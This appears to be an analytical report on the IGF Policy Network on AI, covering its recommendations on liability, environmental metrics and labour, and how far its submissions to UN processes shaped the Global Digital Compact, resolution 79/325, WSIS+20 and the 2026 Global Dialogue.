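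Algorithmic management means using software to hire, monitor, schedule or assess workers. Employers can collect data from computers, vehicles or wearable badges and use it to assign tasks. The report warns that such systems can leave less room for professional judgement, push people to work unsafely and track even bathroom breaks. It suggests that AI could reduce bias in recruitment, but that software that learns from past decisions could also reproduce it, and it does not compare the evidence for these two claims.

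Unions are central to the proposed solution. The model is Germany, where works councils represent a company's employees and negotiate over which technology the employer adopts and how it is used. The chapter recommends committees with equal numbers of workers and managers to oversee AI, and worker involvement in design and testing. A warehouse committee could, for example, ask to see how the software sets packing targets before the employer turns it on. The chapter calls this "workers-led" governance, although equal numbers give workers a veto at most.

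None of the chapter's twelve recommendations deals specifically with data workers. This is a serious omission, because the committees would do little for them. A data labeller in Nairobi often works for a contractor and so would have no seat on a committee at the company that uses the data.

### The Riyadh session

The network presented the report on 17 December 2024 to six panellists, none from a leading AI developer or a union. The official account, the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Governance We Want* (2024), records no open disagreement and describes the feedback as positive. Four of the report's authors wrote this account, which reduces most contributions to a sentence or two, so it is weak evidence that nobody objected.

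Two speakers supported the general approach to liability. Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian non-profit IT for Change wanted rules that ensured accountability at every level of deployment. Mutaz Ghuni, a Saudi government official, wanted governments to address liability throughout the value chain.

Jimena Viveros, a member of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General formed in 2023, went further than the report. She called for a global regime covering creators, operators and users, and for criminal responsibility across the whole life of an AI system. The session's suggestions for future work accordingly include criminal liability. They also include making operators liable, although the chapter's definition already covered organisations that deploy AI.

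Meena Lysko, who runs a South African consultancy, gave the clearest endorsement of the environment chapter and asked for stricter regulation and comprehensive metrics. Gurumurthy supported enforcement and stressed the responsibilities of powerful countries.

Views on interoperability differed mostly in degree. Viveros wanted a cohesive global framework to replace fragmented rules. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, favoured common standards that respected different traditions. Lysko, Ghuni and Yves Iradukunda of Rwanda's technology ministry supported a shared understanding that countries could adapt locally, which is closer to the chapter's position.

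On labour, Benifei compared AI with electricity and the internet and recommended lifelong learning to help workers adapt. Lysko raised child labour in mining, which the labour chapter does not cover. In the account, no speaker responds to the proposal for joint committees.

### Liability rules and environmental metrics after Riyadh

The liability chapter discussed the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. Both powers would have helped the patient in the diagnostic case. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. An EU patient would have to rely on national negligence law or on the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover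 software and make defects easier to prove. The network had described the directive without asking the EU to adopt or drop it, so the withdrawal is not evidence for or against the report's influence.

The proposed task force drew little support even in Riyadh. The session's three calls to action do not mention it, and the Internet Governance Forum does not record any government or organisation offering to convene it. Viveros's proposal for a global regime comes closest, but it called for binding accountability rather than a group of experts to draft principles.

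Environmental metrics did better, since they appear among the session's three key takeaways. But the takeaway specifies neither a unit nor what companies should count, so it falls short of an agreed metric. If governments do agree on one, it will be hard to trace to the network, because Friedman Levy and colleagues drew heavily on a 2022 OECD study of how to measure AI's environmental impact, and a later standard could easily come from the same source. A standard that combined carbon and water with social and economic effects, as the chapter proposed, would be a clearer sign of the network's influence.

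## What the network asked of the United Nations and what was decided

The Kyoto and Riyadh reports mostly did not specify who should act on them. The network's five submissions to the United Nations each went to a specific body or negotiation, so what members wanted is easier to compare with what the UN later decided.

| Date | UN process | What the network mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | High-level Advisory Body on AI | A new international body on AI, red lines, and a stronger IGF |
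| 23 August 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Broader wording on interoperability |
| January 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Open selection of experts, and a Dialogue built on the IGF |
| September 2025 | WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society | A role as a hub for AI research and training |
| 7 May 2026 | First Global Dialogue | Links with the IGF, and working groups with concrete outputs |

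The network's publications give conflicting dates for two of these submissions. The third submission is dated January 2025, and the Internet Governance Forum's page about the network gives the same month, but the main text of the 2025 report gives February. The WSIS+20 submission is dated September 2025, but the page and the report both give October. Members probably finished each text in one month and delivered it in the next.

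### The High-level Advisory Body

The High-level Advisory Body's task was to recommend how the world should govern AI. It published an interim report in December 2023 and accepted comments until 31 March 2024, according to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*.

Network members drafted their reply in weekly calls. Chin (2024), in *UN HLAB's AI consultation*, gave them until 10 March to comment. In the chat log from one call, members disagreed over whose principles to cite. One suggested using EU principles for an open internet. Another objected that many countries in the Global South had different circumstances, and pointed to "historical power dynamics". The final text supports openness without mentioning the EU.

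Much of the IGF Policy Network on AI's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Input to the UN AI Advisory Body* (2024) repeats the interoperability recommendations from the Kyoto report, but the new proposals are bolder. Members asked for an international AI governance body that would set standards and get much of its money from levies on AI companies. They also wanted a global recall system for "contaminated" large models and a public "denylist" of people and organisations that had crossed agreed red lines. One such red line would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval.

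Four of the red lines closely follow a statement that Chinese and Western AI scientists issued after meeting in Beijing that same month, so anyone who found similar wording in a later UN text could easily credit the wrong group.

The proposals are also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the submission, members suggest building on existing institutions and praise a decentralised system in which no outside authority can impose coordination.

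*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a small AI office within the UN Secretariat and left the idea of an international AI agency for further reflection. It also recommended a scientific panel that would report annually, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, and work to make countries' AI rules interoperable. The executive summary names the IGF twice, each time in a list of UN meetings or agencies that could contribute, but does not name the network.

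The network had asked for interoperability, but so had the Advisory Body in the interim report that members were answering. According to the IGF Policy Network on AI's *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting I* (2024), the Advisory Body received the Kyoto report only in early 2024, after publishing the interim report.

### The Compact's language on interoperability

The Global Digital Compact is a better test of the network's influence, because the network proposed exact wording. Members agreed on 30 May 2024 to comment on the draft, and the facilitators planned to circulate a first version within days, according to the IGF Policy Network on AI's *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting II* (2024). The finished letter is dated 23 August, by which time governments had reached their third revision and were a month from adopting the Compact.

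In the letter, the IGF Policy Network on AI welcomed what the draft already said about interoperability, so the idea's presence in the final version is not evidence that the letter had any effect. Any effect would have to appear in the amendments.

The network proposed amending a paragraph that called on standards organisations to cooperate on interoperable AI standards. It wanted the paragraph to call on regulatory agencies too, and to cover "regulatory norms" as well as standards. This would have committed governments to something like the legislative cooperation that the Kyoto report recommended. The final paragraph still addresses only standards organisations and covers only standards. Governments also did not adopt an amendment saying that governance frameworks should be "adaptable, transparent, and reflective of global needs".

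The Compact recognises the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance. It does not mention the network or give the forum a specific role in governing AI.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In the Compact, governments committed to creating two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess research on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments and others together to discuss policy. Governments still had to decide how both would work, and the diplomats leading the talks asked for written views. The IGF Policy Network on AI (2025) sent a detailed response. The General Assembly settled the terms on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325.

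| What the network asked for | What the resolution provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year terms, with about a third of the panel replaced each year | Three-year terms, without yearly rotation | Partly met |
| Annual reports that synthesise the evidence | One summary report a year | Met |
| An open call for nominations | An open call by the Secretary-General | Met |
| Two co-chairs chosen by the panel | The panel elects two, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Met |
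| An independent multistakeholder committee to assess candidates | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them | Not met |
| A multistakeholder advisory committee to support both bodies | No such committee | Not met |
| A Dialogue that uses the panel's reports as a basis for discussion | The panel presents its report to the Dialogue | Met |
| A Dialogue built on the IGF, possibly meeting alongside it each year | An annual Dialogue alongside other UN meetings in Geneva and New York | Not met |

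The network got a fair share of what it asked for, but most of the successful requests were ones that many people would have made. Fixed terms and open calls are common for expert bodies. Four months before the network wrote its requests, the Advisory Body had already recommended an annual report and a dialogue to discuss it.

The network's unusual requests are more informative about its influence. The proposed advisory committee is much like the IGF's own MAG, with representatives of different groups and about a third of its members replaced each year. Few organisations outside the IGF were likely to suggest that design. If the resolution had included it, that would have been fairly good evidence of influence, particularly since the network wrote seven months before the vote.

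The network and the General Assembly used similar wording on interoperability because both were repeating the Compact, which governments had agreed in 2024. The resolution's themes for the Dialogue include "the interoperability and compatibility of artificial intelligence governance approaches", according to the United Nations. The network had asked, in almost the same words, for a Dialogue that supported this. Its submission cites paragraph 55(b) of the Compact as the source of the phrase.

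The network's clearest defeat was over where the Dialogue would meet. The resolution placed the first meeting alongside AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)'s summit in Geneva, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The network had listed AI for Good among the existing platforms that the Dialogue should draw on. Governments therefore followed its general advice to use an existing meeting, but they did not choose the IGF.

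### WSIS+20 and the IGF's permanent mandate

An early draft of the WSIS+20 agreement, published in August 2025, promised more AI research and training and emphasised using resources the UN already had. In the network's next submission, *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence input to the 20-year review* (2025), the facilitators offered the network as a hub for this work. They pointed to the IGF's national and regional forums, its youth network, and its contacts with judges and members of parliament. They did not describe any courses or research projects, or estimate what the hub would cost.

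The final agreement, resolution 80/173, made the IGF permanent in December 2025. Many organisations had campaigned for this, but the network did not ask for it in its submission, so there is little reason to credit the submission with the decision.

The network does not seem to have become the hub it offered to be. The Internet Governance Forum's page about the network's 2026 plans cites resolution 80/173 only as context. If the network had taken on that role, the Forum would presumably have advertised it there.

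### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. The IGF Policy Network on AI's *PNAI Submission* (2026), sent two months earlier, called for closer links with the IGF and the network. Members suggested that the Scientific Panel present its findings at the IGF, and that working groups produce model guidelines and audit tools. They wanted government representatives to co-lead sessions with people from outside government. They also thought the Dialogue could prepare the ground for a "Global Pact on AI Governance".

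Other organisations made similar requests. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at an Indian law university, also recommended multistakeholder working groups and said the organisers should learn from the IGF. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) called for close integration with existing UN work, especially that of the UN human rights office.

The United Nations invited both governments and other stakeholders to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, which resembles the network's idea of joint leadership. The invitation is undated, so it may have come before the network's suggestion.

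More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue's formal product was a summary by the co-chairs. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists four areas where they saw views converging:

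- AI's promise for development, weighed against its risks
- the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, particularly the protection of children
- international cooperation on "inclusive and interoperable approaches"

Neither CADE's account nor the abstract mentions the IGF or the network. The network had been asking for the last item since 2023, but that item had also been in the Compact for almost two years by July 2026.

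Civil society groups gave the meeting mixed reviews. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticizes the discussions for largely omitting the use of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. It also questions whether the meeting can lead to action, because the UN lacks the legal authority to turn such talks into decisions.

The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praises the co-chairs for trying to include different stakeholders, but the group of civil society organisations behind it wanted firmer content. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the group asked for red lines against biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases the threat from chemical or biological weapons. It also encouraged the co-chairs to attend the IGF and consult more widely there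 before the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York in May 2027. This was a suggestion for an informal link, whereas the network had wanted a formal one a year and a half earlier.

People outside government had some access in Geneva. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, gave a keynote during the governmental segment, according to APC (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* describes a civil society event the next day at which the co-chairs spoke.

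### The network's review of itself

Before the Geneva meeting, the network had also considered how to increase its influence. The IGF's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI)* had announced that the 2025 cycle would return to interoperability, liability, the environment and labour, but the report that members published that November is mainly about the network itself.

The survey received 24 responses, 20 of them from people already active in the IGF, so it shows little about how outsiders saw the network. Its questions covered the IGF's "unique role" and how to maximise its impact, but not whether anyone had used the Kyoto or Riyadh reports.

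The session in Lillestrøm had a similar limitation, since several of its rapporteurs were active members. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025) records wide support for the IGF and the network as places for global coordination. It also notes that researchers complained of struggling to navigate overlapping AI frameworks and wanted simpler guidance.

The report mainly recommends turning the network, which has a one-year mandate, into a permanent AI track within the IGF with consistent resources. It also calls for the network to publish annual data on its active contributors, so that members can see whether one region or type of organisation dominates. This would require few resources and improve on the author lists in the earlier reports, which do not show how much each person contributed. Other proposals include mentors for newcomers, two "Regional Leads" for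 each region, and liaison or observer roles for the IGF at bodies such as the G7 and the OECD.

One suggestion had become weaker by the final report. At a webinar in June, someone proposed that the IGF become a "test bed" for checking whether AI policy instruments were practical and held anyone to account, much like the review participants had suggested in Addis Ababa. In the final report, the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence instead offers a space to test and discuss early ideas before they become international rules. Governments might find that useful, but it would not show whether they follow existing rules.

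On influence, the report claims only that the network took part in consultations that "informed" the Compact and WSIS+20, which does not mean the network changed either text.

In July 2026, the Internet Governance Forum still described the network's 2026 cycle as "launching soon" and had not confirmed its subjects. The only 2026 output on the network's page was the May submission to the Global Dialogue. The plan was for another report centred on how the network could make global AI governance more inclusive, so members may spend a second year largely on their own role.

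### Is the IGF a talking shop?

Critics have long said that discussion at the IGF does not lead to action. Jeremy Malcolm argued in his 2008 book *Multi-Stakeholder Governance and the Internet Governance Forum* that the forum was neglecting its mandate to make recommendations. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, said that the forum lacked actionable outcomes and that too few governments and companies took part. The IGF introduced policy networks in 2021, partly to produce more concrete proposals.

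The AI network's dealings with the UN partly support these critics. Governments took up few of its distinctive requests, and it used a lot of its later submissions to ask for a role. But the Global Network Initiative makes much the same complaint about the Global Dialogue, which attracted dozens of ministers. Senior officials can attend a meeting that has no power to decide anything, so moving AI discussions out of the IGF does not solve the problem.

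Defenders reply that the forum works through people and shared ideas. The network wrote in its 2025 report that policy networks have an impact through discussion and common understanding, which "continue to inspire and inform decision making". This is plausible, and there were contacts that could have made it possible. In April 2024 Chengetai Masango of the IGF Secretariat told members that collaboration with the Advisory Body could be good. Jimena Viveros, who sat on that body, spoke at the Riyadh session in December, but the body had already published its final report. She also brought her own liability proposal, so in this case the ideas may have passed from the UN's experts to the network.

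The 2025 survey had no question where people could describe using what they learned in a sub-group, for instance to help draft a law.
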